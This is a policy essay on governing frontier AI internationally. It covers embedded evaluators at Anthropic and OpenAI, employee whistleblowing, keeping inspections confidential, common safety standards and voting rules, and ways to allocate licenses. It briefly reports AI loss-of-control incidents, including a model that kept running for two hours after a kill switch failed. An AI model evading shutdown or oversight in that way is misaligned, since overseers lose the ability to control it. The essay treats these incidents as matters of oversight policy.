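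Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from those at OpenAI for Apollo Research, one of the four assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Office space and company hardware | A secure environment on site |
| Data | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff; no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
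| People | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, within the same limits | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Time | A resident team of six | A team of six for four months |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

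Anthropic has largely kept its promise, but only for one evaluator, METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. This comparison flatters Anthropic a little, because a bank examiner represents a regulator and the bank cannot refuse one.

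OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. METR's first assignment is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce, which will review OpenAI's alignment tests, has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, primarily for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

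Neither company has agreed to surprise visits or announced that an outsider will count its compute. A license could require both. Placing six resident inspectors at each of ten developers would take only 60 people.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to Common Dreams (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project replied that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so his plan might let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to treating an inspection as proof of safety, but it applies less to inspections that check whether a developer kept its agents off the internet.

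### Employees as a source

An employee can tell inspectors about a problem the inspectors would never have thought to look for, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If someone at OpenAI who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee with bad news would have to let the company know before explaining it to Apollo, and many would rather keep quiet.

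Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects the review, because a report listing many refusals would embarrass OpenAI.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in the fall of 2026 has probably made employees more cautious. The company said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

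California's frontier AI law protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report dangers to the authorities, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. An international regime would need equivalent protection in every member country, and a way for employees to reach inspectors without going through their employer. This would be hardest to arrange where the developer is the state, because an engineer in a government laboratory who spoke to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for espionage.

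Courts can also obtain information that a company would prefer to keep private. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judge can order a company to hand over internal messages, including the Slack messages that the embedded assessors cannot read. But lawsuits take a long time and usually start after something has gone wrong.

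### Keeping what inspectors learn confidential

Developers worry that inspectors will take their methods to a competitor, which is a reasonable fear, since the evaluator METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reports that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property. For example, a model's architecture is a valuable secret, but it can also affect how much of the model's reasoning appears as text that a monitor can read.

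The companies and evaluators have tried or discussed several remedies:

- Company staff could watch the inspectors at work. This protects secrets, but employees will be less frank with a colleague listening.
- Inspectors could be barred from working at two developers at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". There are few qualified evaluators, so long waiting periods would soon use them up.
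- Companies could withhold some secrets altogether, as Anthropic does with details of its models' architecture. METR then has less to go on when a risk depends on those details.
- Files could stay on the developer's premises, as they did in the summer trial at OpenAI. Inspectors would still leave with whatever they remembered.
- Companies could black out sensitive passages. METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, which discourages abuse, but readers still cannot see the evidence.

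These measures are meant for American evaluators and American companies, which can sue one another for breach of contract. They would be much weaker against an inspector who passed secrets to a foreign government. The United States would not want a Chinese official reading Anthropic's training code, and China would not want an American in a DeepSeek data center. If the military used the same data center, even the times when it was busy might be secret.

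Secrets can also get out without inspectors. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the level of security likely to stop criminal hackers or disloyal employees, let alone a capable state. A government with good hackers may already be able to steal much of what an inspector could see, which weakens the case for keeping inspectors out.

Arms control has some better tools for inspections between rivals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer their concerns in other ways. The same rules would suit a count of AI chips, because inspectors can count chips with the screens off.

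Inspectors might check more sensitive facts with a machine that shows only whether a test was passed. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments for measuring material from nuclear weapons, but they never put them into use under an agreement. An AI version could be a sealed computer in the developer's building that repeats part of a training run and reports only whether the results match. The developer would have to trust that the computer sent out nothing else, and the inspectors would have to trust that the developer had not altered it. No AI developer is known to have tried anything similar on a frontier run.

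An international regime could begin by leaving the most sensitive work to national regulators. Foreign inspectors would count chips and check meters, while each country's own officials read the logs, interviewed the engineers and examined the models. This fits the plan to certify national regulators, and it would expose few secrets. But China would know roughly how much compute American developers had used and would have to trust the American regulator's account of what they had done with it. The United States would be in the same position with China.

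## Setting and revising common safety standards among rivals

The United States and China could rely on each other's regulators only if both regulators applied the same written standard. Competing companies and governments would have to agree on that standard and keep revising it as models improved.

### Methods, results and safety cases

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an automatic kill switch failed on 20 September 2026 and an AI model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A standard could address that kind of failure by requiring a particular method, a particular result, or a safety case.

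A method standard specifies what developers must do. For example, it might require every training cluster to have an automatic shut-off that the developer tests once a week. An inspector can check this easily, but a developer could follow the rule exactly and still have a shut-off that fails when it is needed.

A result standard specifies what has to happen and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, a model might have to stop within one minute of being ordered to in at least 999 of 1,000 trials. Such a standard works only if someone can measure the result. Regulators can also set much broader goals, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure," an example from *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A goal that broad will not go out of date, but rivals could keep disagreeing about whether a model meets it.

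A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British reactor operators already have to provide one. In the kill-switch example, the developer would claim that no single failure could leave a model running long enough to do serious harm. It would then explain why, and attach the design, the test records and an account of past failures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases for both companies' own decisions and government regulation, but says more work is needed before they can substantially inform decisions.

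Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that AI researchers have adopted the term but little of the practice. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write about arguments for releasing a finished model, which often amount to saying that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also found a published AI template that offered evidence for the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" but no argument connecting the two.

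A badly made safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. But a developer that wants to release a model still has a strong interest in concluding that it is safe, so someone else has to be able to reject the argument.

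Rivals could check one another's compliance with method standards most easily. An inspector from a competing company or country could confirm that a test environment has no internet connection without learning how the model works. Compliance with result standards is harder to check because the inspector needs access to the model. In September, Elon Musk proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. Competitors would have the expertise and motive to find faults, but they would also learn what their rival's next product could do, and might exaggerate its dangers. A neutral laboratory could run the same tests and report only whether the model passed.

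Safety cases would be the hardest for rivals to share, because a good one describes the model's training, its weaknesses and the defenses around it. National regulators would have to read the full versions and give foreign governments summaries. An international standard should therefore rely on methods and results where it can, and use safety cases for dangers that nobody can yet measure.

### What developers already have in common

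In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. Each company could choose its own thresholds. The companies included the Chinese developer Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*.

The resulting frameworks have similar outlines. METR's 2025 comparison of 12 of them, cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), found that all 12 specify who is accountable, nine have capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. But a company can include such a condition without having a workable plan for acting on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only Meta combined a clear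 commitment to pause development with a clear process for deciding when to do so.

The thresholds differ a good deal. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on harm, and applies if a model would help attackers enough to cause additional expected damage "at severe scale". OpenAI's two thresholds depend on what the model can do, such as carrying out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It put off setting one, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, though it still tests for these abilities.

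The companies' written policies are closer on biological weapons. All three have a lower threshold for a model that would help people with limited training or resources make or use such weapons. But in April 2026 Anthropic said its threshold was worded too loosely for the company to be confident whether a model had crossed it. The companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot check the results.

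Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor, which any company could exceed. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it would be based on expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $2 billion. If a model raised the success rate to 3%, it would add $1 billion to that total. A regulator could set a limit on this added harm, regardless of the model's abilities or the developer's methods.

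Their cyberattack estimate shows how far this is from a usable standard. They put the extra harm from a model anyone can use online at about $68 billion a year, but most of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses. They compare this annual figure with a $1 billion limit from California's law, which applies to a single incident. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

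### The EU code and the national institutes

The European Union has the most detailed common standard so far. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

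A signatory to the code must write a safety framework and review it at least once a year. Before releasing a model in the EU, it must also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The code therefore combines a method standard with something close to a safety case. It does not set common capability thresholds, so two companies can define unacceptable risk differently and both comply.

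Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Meta refused, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking the underlying law, the AI Act, in August 2026.

National AI safety institutes could make the tests more alike. Governments set up an international network of institutes in November 2024, and its members have since tested several models together. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the same tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in setup could change the scores. Later exercises tested models in several languages and models working as agents. The institutes have learned from these exercises how to run comparable tests, but the exercises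 do not set a pass mark for release. China is also not in the network.

Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the EU code, American state laws and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. Combining them would take a lot of work even without any political disagreement.

Two more recent efforts are still mostly plans. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has said how it would enforce the standards. In November, six countries and ten companies signed a "Paris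 call" that included a promise to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories included OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, Meta, or the American or Chinese government. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

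### Why rivals disagree

Developers tend to prefer tests they expect to pass. Google has proposed annual audits that would initially focus on whether a company followed its own stated process, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, but a company that writes its own process can make it easy to follow. Under OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, the government would develop some tests with the companies being tested. The companies know the most about their models, so it makes sense to consult them, but they should not have the final say. Incumbents could also write standards that keep competitors out.

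Governments disagree about which risks a safety standard should cover. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan limits "safety" to catastrophes, leaving out privacy, fraud and discrimination. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group with Chinese and British leaders, covers much more. It praises China's rules for labeling AI-generated content and treats export controls and "technological blockades" as obstacles to cooperation. The United States is unlikely to accept a safety standard that treats its own chip controls as part of the problem. Friendly countries may also differ, since Japan's prime minister said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

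Detailed tests can also reveal secrets. A test of whether a model can break into a power station's control system might show a foreign government where the system is weak. Examiners can keep the questions secret so that developers don't train their models to do well on them, but then a developer that fails cannot tell whether the test was fair.

Khan finds that there is not yet an agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Even ordinary definitions can take years to settle. The United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later it still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Standards must also be public for developers to follow them, but the US government published no criteria when it had two Anthropic models suspended in June 2026.

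*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that the subject of a standard should depend on which countries are setting it. Friendly countries could agree on capability thresholds, which depend on how much risk a society will accept. The United States and China could start with rules that build trust, such as plans for responding to an incident. This is a sensible first step, but an incident plan applies only after something has gone wrong, and a license must also specify which models a developer may train or release.

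### Three licensees and two thresholds

Suppose three licensees have to agree on a cyber threshold of either 20% or 50%. The test measures the percentage of simulated attacks on a well-defended network that a model completes. Any model that reaches the threshold needs extra security, which would delay its release by several months.

| Licensee | Its model's score | With a 20% threshold | With a 50% threshold |
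|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Delayed | Not affected |
| B | 15% | Not affected | Not affected |
| C | 10% | Not affected | Not affected |

B and C prefer 20%, since it would delay only their competitor A. A prefers 50%. If the decision has to be unanimous, A vetoes 20%. B and C then accept 50%, which does not affect any of the three developers' models, because the alternative is no threshold at all.

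With a two-thirds majority, the 20% threshold would win by two votes to one, but only if B expected to stay below it. If B's next model were likely to score 25%, B would vote with A, and the weaker rule would win under either procedure. Even when B and C vote for the stricter threshold, they are not doing so for safety. Majority voting stops one company from vetoing a strict standard, but it does not give the majority a reason to support one.

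The companies could also bargain. Company A might accept a 20% threshold if it had six months to prepare, which would be better for safety than a 50% threshold that took effect immediately. In an international regime, governments would probably do the voting, but each would face pressure to protect its own developers.

Unanimity gets harder as the number of licensees grows. If each licensee independently has an 80% chance of accepting a strict rule, the chance that all accept falls from 51% with three licensees (0.8³) to 11% with ten (0.8¹⁰). The chance that at least two-thirds accept barely changes, from 90% with three to 88% with ten.

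### How other fields change their rules

| Decision rule | Example | Who can block a change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Conference on Disarmament | Any member | No treaty completed since 1996 |
| Qualified majority, with a right to notify differences | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | More than a third of its Council | About two years to adopt a rule |
| Acceptance unless enough states object | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | More than a third of the treaty's members, or those with half the world's shipping tonnage | About two years from circulating a proposal |
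| Technical committee | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Any determined member, since it works by consensus | Five years for the Basel II rules, then time for national laws |

ICAO's Council has 36 members and can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds vote. A country that cannot or will not follow the standard has to notify ICAO of the difference. This keeps one country from holding up everyone else. Countries still have a reason to comply, because other countries need not recognize aircraft and crew certificates that fall below the minimum.

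The process can still be slow. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, ICAO took until November 2015 to adopt a standard for tracking airliners every 15 minutes, and the standard took effect three years later. ICAO can also move quickly when the danger is clear and the change is simple. In February 2016 it banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect on 1 April.

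A right to notify differences would be risky for AI because if the United States opted out of a threshold, the rule would no longer apply to most of the developers it was written for. The other members would need to be able to refuse American models that did not meet the threshold, as countries can refuse to recognize substandard aircraft certificates.

Under the 1960 version of the main treaty on ship safety, an amendment needed the express acceptance of two-thirds of the members, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the 1974 version, once members adopt an amendment to the technical rules, it takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object, so governments that don't respond no longer delay it. After the attacks of September 2001, the International Maritime Organization adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and they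 were in force by July 2004.

An AI treaty could copy this, but not the rule that lets countries with half the world's tonnage block a change. If the treaty used computing power in place of tonnage, the United States could block any amendment alone, and China could not. A simple count of countries would be more acceptable to China and much less acceptable to the United States.

Experts may find it easier than diplomats to agree on common standards, but they are not necessarily quicker. The Basel Committee, which consists of central bankers and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, published its first proposal for Basel II in June 1999 and the final version in June 2004, for use from the end of 2006. It finished the last major part of Basel III in December 2017. The committee's rules have no legal force until governments adopt them, and the EU began applying most of that part only in 2025.

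Bank rules also show the risk of letting companies measure their own compliance. Basel II let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their loans were, which helped determine how much capital they needed. Regulators later found that banks could reach very different answers for the same set of loans. Under Basel III, a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. AI developers that choose their own tests and thresholds are in much the same position, and a common floor would similarly limit the damage.

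In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that government regulators and conventional standards bodies would adapt too slowly to AI. He proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers, and that certified developers get protection from some lawsuits. The bodies could try different standards and compete with one another. Ball includes safeguards to stop them from competing to be the most lenient, but these depend on one government overseeing all the bodies. No single government oversees bodies in different countries, so a developer could choose a lenient one in a country that wanted its business.

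### Keeping up with AI

An AI test can become obsolete in less than two years. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. About 14 months later, models had solved them all, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch corrected the set in between, so the two scores are not exactly comparable. If an international body had used the test as a threshold from the start and needed two years to replace it, the threshold would have been useless for the last ten months.

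The leading developer on Epoch's index of overall capability changed about every seven weeks at the median. At that rate, the lead might change around 15 times in the two years ICAO needs to adopt a standard. A government negotiating for the leader could find that company behind by the time the rule took effect. That might make compromise easier, since nobody could be sure whom a strict rule would hurt.

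Fast progress would also change the example of the three licensees. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by an average of more than six percentage points a month. At that rate, A's model would rise from 40% to the weaker threshold of 50% in less than two months. So a lax threshold that cannot easily be changed may be worth more than it seems, although A would know this and might hold out for a higher one.

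Some rules, such as a ban on connecting test agents to the internet, should still make sense after several generations of models. The treaty could contain these rules and make them slow and difficult to amend. A technical committee could set the tests and thresholds, which go out of date sooner, by qualified majority, and change them within weeks in an emergency. National laws would have to make these changes binding without a new act of parliament each time. Australia announced in November that it plans to require frontier companies to respond to updated standards as technologies change, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), but it has not yet published draft legislation.

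The committee could not change binding rules at will. As Khan points out, an American agency normally has to announce a new rule, take comments and give reasons. This slows the agency down but also makes it harder for the companies with the most technical knowledge to shape the rules in private. An emergency change could take effect at once and lapse after a few months unless the committee completed the usual process.

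### Rules that change without a vote

An automatic trigger changes a rule when something measurable happens. For example, once any model scored 80% on a test, the licensing body could replace that test with a harder one it had already prepared. The members would have to agree on the trigger only once, before they knew whose model would set it off.

A formula could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, but estimates of that improvement vary widely. Ball puts it at around 400% a year, which, taken literally, would mean a fivefold gain each year. To keep pace, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 8 × 10²³ in three years, about an eighth of the level it would reach by halving every nine months. Without regular correction, an automatic formula could miss dangerous models or cover hundreds of harmless ones.

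Anterola and colleagues suggest a trigger for stricter rules on AI that automates AI research. Regulators would measure how fast AI was progressing, establish the normal trend, and apply the stricter rules if a new model broke that trend. They would not have to predict exactly what harm such a model would do. The trigger would work poorly if developers kept their best models to themselves, so the licensing body would also need test results for unreleased models.

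Expiry dates would force members to reconsider a standard, but if the standard lapses by default, anyone who dislikes it only has to stall to end it. OpenAI's plan has a similar weakness. According to Khan, the government would have to test a model before release, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would be almost as good for the developer as no agency.

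A better arrangement would replace an expired standard with a stricter one. In the example, the treaty could set the threshold at 20% unless the licensees unanimously agreed on something else. A could no longer get 50% by refusing to agree, and would have to offer B and C something in return for a higher threshold. But B and C could now refuse any compromise to hold A back, which is one reason the country with the leading developer might never sign a treaty with that clause.

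## Dividing licenses among states and companies

If the treaty capped the number of licenses, a developer could meet every safety standard and still be turned away. Without a cap, the licensing body would license every applicant that met the standard, as aviation regulators do with airlines. Even if governments settled on a cap of five, they could still disagree about who should get the licenses.

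The main argument for a cap is that a developer with few rivals can more easily slow down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that if one company holds back a harmful product, a competitor may sell it instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) A leader with competitors close behind also has less time to pause and test new safeguards. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such a race mathematically and finds that consolidating the market can make people better off, but only in some circumstances.

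A cap on the number of developers also leaves fewer places from which a spy could steal a model. It does little to reduce the cost of inspection, which would be low even with ten developers.

However, a cap makes licenses valuable simply because they are scarce, and it can keep out a newcomer that is safer than the license holders. Developers denied a license keep their chips and engineers, and can continue their work if their governments refuse to sign the agreement. An uncapped regime avoids these problems only if the standard is reasonable, because a very strict standard would effectively cap the number of licenses.

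### Five licenses and eight applicants

Suppose there are five licenses and eight applicants: four American, two Chinese, one European and one from the Gulf. All the figures are invented.

| Applicant | Rank by capability | Safety score | Highest bid for a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 1 | 1 | 90 | $50 billion |
| US 2 | 2 | 80 | $45 billion |
| US 3 | 3 | 70 | $40 billion |
| US 4 | 4 | 55 | $35 billion |
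| China 1 | 5 | 65 | $30 billion |
| China 2 | 6 | 60 | $20 billion |
| Europe | 7 | 85 | $10 billion |
| Gulf | 8 | 75 | $60 billion |

The licensing body could choose among them in at least six ways.

| Rule | How it works | Who wins | Who would probably refuse to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing developers first | The applicants with the most capable models win | US 1, 2, 3 and 4; China 1 | China, Europe, the Gulf |
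| Fixed national shares | The treaty gives the US two licenses and the others one each | US 1 and 2; China 1; Europe; Gulf | The US, perhaps China |
| Safety score | The highest scores win | US 1, 2 and 3; Europe; Gulf | China |
| Auction | The highest bids win | US 1, 2, 3 and 4; Gulf | China, Europe |
| Lottery | The body draws five names | Any five | The US, China |
| Rotation | Each applicant works for five years in every eight | All eight, five at a time | The US, China |

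None of these rules is likely to bring in both the United States and China.

Giving existing developers priority for licenses disrupts the industry least, but it rewards companies for having raced to the frontier before the treaty. If companies knew the cutoff date in advance, they would race harder. In the example, this rule also gives a license to US 4, which has the worst safety score.

Fixed shares guarantee every region a license, but they would require the United States to close two working companies. China might also object to getting half as many licenses as the United States. If the treaty instead gave those two countries two licenses each and Europe one, the Gulf would have none and the United States would still object to closing companies.

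Scoring on safety would be the best rule if the scores were reliable. Under this rule, the last license would go to US 3, with 70 points, rather than to China 1, with 65. Current tests are not reliable enough to justify closing a company over five points. China would also distrust the examiners. An open-weight developer would probably score badly however careful it was, because it can't recall a model after publishing it.

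In an auction, nobody has to judge the applicants' merits. But the Gulf developer has the weakest model and still outbids everyone, because its government is rich. The European developer comes last despite having the second-best safety score.

A lottery would give each applicant a 5 in 8 chance of winning a license. The safest applicant would have a 3 in 8 chance of losing, and there would be about a 1 in 9 chance that neither Chinese applicant wins. Few governments would sign a treaty that might close their best company at random.

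Rotation treats everyone equally over eight years. But a company would have to stop frontier work for three of those years while still paying for its data centers and staff, and it would be very tempted to train models secretly.

Letting licenses expire is more practical. The body could issue them for, say, two years and then reallocate them under any of the other rules, which would give states and companies that missed out a reason to stay in the regime. But a holder that doubted it would win again might rush to get as much as possible out of its two years.

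With no cap on licenses and a pass mark of 60, seven of the eight applicants would get licenses, including at least one in every region. Only US 4 would fail, and it could improve and apply again. Governments would find this arrangement much easier to sign than any of the six rules. But if the pass mark rose to 75, only four applicants would pass, none of them Chinese, so governments would fight over the pass mark instead.

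### Battleships, frequencies and morphine

Great powers have accepted fixed national shares before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. Japan had wanted 70% of the American limit but settled for 60%, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases.

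The five countries scrapped or canceled dozens of large warships and nearly stopped building new ones for more than a decade. But the treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, which are smaller, so the countries competed in building those instead. Japan's lower share also became a grievance there. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later.

National shares of frontier AI would probably become outdated sooner than the shares of battleships set by naval treaties. Battleships took years to build, so the ranking of fleets changed slowly, while the leading AI developer can change within weeks. Developers would also put more effort into the kinds of model the treaty didn't limit, just as navies turned to cruisers when battleships were limited.

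Governments have tried both lotteries and auctions for radio frequencies. In the 1980s the United States gave out many mobile phone licenses by lottery and received nearly 400,000 applications, many from people who did not intend to run a network. A group of dentists won the license for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a phone company for $41 million. A lottery for AI licenses would need to ban resale and admit only developers that had already met the standard.

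Britain auctioned five mobile licenses among 13 bidders in 2000 and raised £22.5 billion. The government reserved one license for a newcomer, and the four existing operators won the other four. An auction of AI licenses would probably also favor established companies unless it reserved one for a newcomer.

For most satellite positions, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gives priority to whoever files first. Poorer countries feared that none would be left by the time they could afford a satellite, so in 1988 the members agreed to set aside at least one position for each member in certain frequency bands. The first-come rule also encouraged speculation. Tonga, which had no satellites, claimed 16 positions around that time, kept several after other countries protested, and rented them out. A claim now lapses if nobody uses the position within seven years. An AI license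 could likewise lapse if its holder trained no models, though the deadline would need to be much shorter.

The best precedent for avoiding national shares is the manufacture of medical drugs such as morphine. In 1931 Britain backed a plan to divide world production of these drugs among the manufacturing countries. Fagundes (2026) describes the plan as dividing production among the five European countries with the largest drug industries, and says that Japan, which played an essential part in the negotiations, opposed it. A minister told Parliament that the conference had not adopted the plan (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 September 1931 vol 256 c1281*, 1931).

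The conference limited the total quantity of drugs instead. Each government estimates how much of each drug its patients and scientists will need in the coming year, and an international body reviews the estimates. If a country estimates that it needs 100 kg of morphine and has already imported 80 kg, exporters may send it only 20 kg more. Any country may license a manufacturer, so no treaty has to specify which countries can have an industry.

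The narcotics control system covered even countries that had not joined, according to *The Control of Narcotic Drugs and the Concept of International Administration*. *The international system of narcotics control* reports that the system impressed governments enough that in November 1932 the Council of the League of Nations asked for a study of whether similar controls could work for arms. The Council wanted the study for the disarmament conference, which collapsed without agreeing on any such controls.

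The drug controls largely stopped legal factories from supplying the illegal trade, but secret factories took over much of it. Many poor countries still get far less morphine than their patients need. The estimates of need would also be hard to copy for AI, because nobody can count the frontier models the world needs the way a hospital counts its patients. The more useful lesson is that governments accepted a limit on total production after failing to agree on who could produce. For AI, that would mean a limit on compute rather than on the number of developers.

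### Countries with no developer

Most countries have no company that could use a frontier license. Their governments might instead ask for guaranteed access to models, a share of the revenue, or votes on the rules.

Access has become a more urgent concern since June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model for foreigners. An Economist editorial republished by Mint advises other countries to make sure their businesses can switch to non-American models that run on non-American data centers. A license could instead forbid its holder from cutting off customers in a member country except for a stated safety reason, but the United States would have to give up a power to restrict foreign access that it has only just begun to use.

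Revenue would be easier to divide but might not amount to much per person. If the five winners in the imagined auction each paid the highest losing bid, $30 billion, the total would be $150 billion, or $25 for each of the roughly six billion people who live outside the four applicant regions.

The law of the sea treaty has a more ambitious version, under which a company that applies to mine the international seabed can be required to identify two sites of similar value. The international authority then keeps one for itself or for developing countries. The United States has never joined the treaty, partly because of these seabed rules, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law.

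Votes are the easiest concession for the leading countries to offer, but could become the most damaging to them. If every country had one vote, countries without developers could outvote the United States and China on every standard. Intelsat, an intergovernmental body set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, had two chambers. Bostrom explains that members voted in one according to their investment and use, and each country had one vote in the other. The United States dominated at first, and other countries gradually gained power.

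Countries without a developer have some leverage, because a company that can't get a license might move to one of them. After a 1925 treaty required permits for drug imports, traders sent shipments through countries that had not signed it, according to the Canadian Senate Special Committee on Illegal Drugs' *The International Legal Environment*. A country with cheap electricity and enough chips could offer AI developers a similar way around licensing.

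### Sharing ownership instead of licenses

In the version of Bostrom's model with several AI companies, the companies remain under corporate control, as now, but people and governments around the world can buy shares. Each company's home government sets the safety rules and promises not to nationalize the company, force foreigners to sell, or tax the profits away. Bostrom doesn't say whether he prefers one company or several, and he presents the model as an option to compare with others.

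Shares could carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 1,000 shares of the first class, 100 of the second and one of the third, each class would have 1,000 votes. The owner of the single share in the third class would then have a third of the votes but less than 0.1% of the profits. Anyone could buy the first class, but the other two might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, which would give governments a reason to accept one.

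He suggests capping any one country's stake in each company at perhaps 20%. In the example of the eight applicants, a European country that got no license could still own a fifth of each of the five licensed companies.

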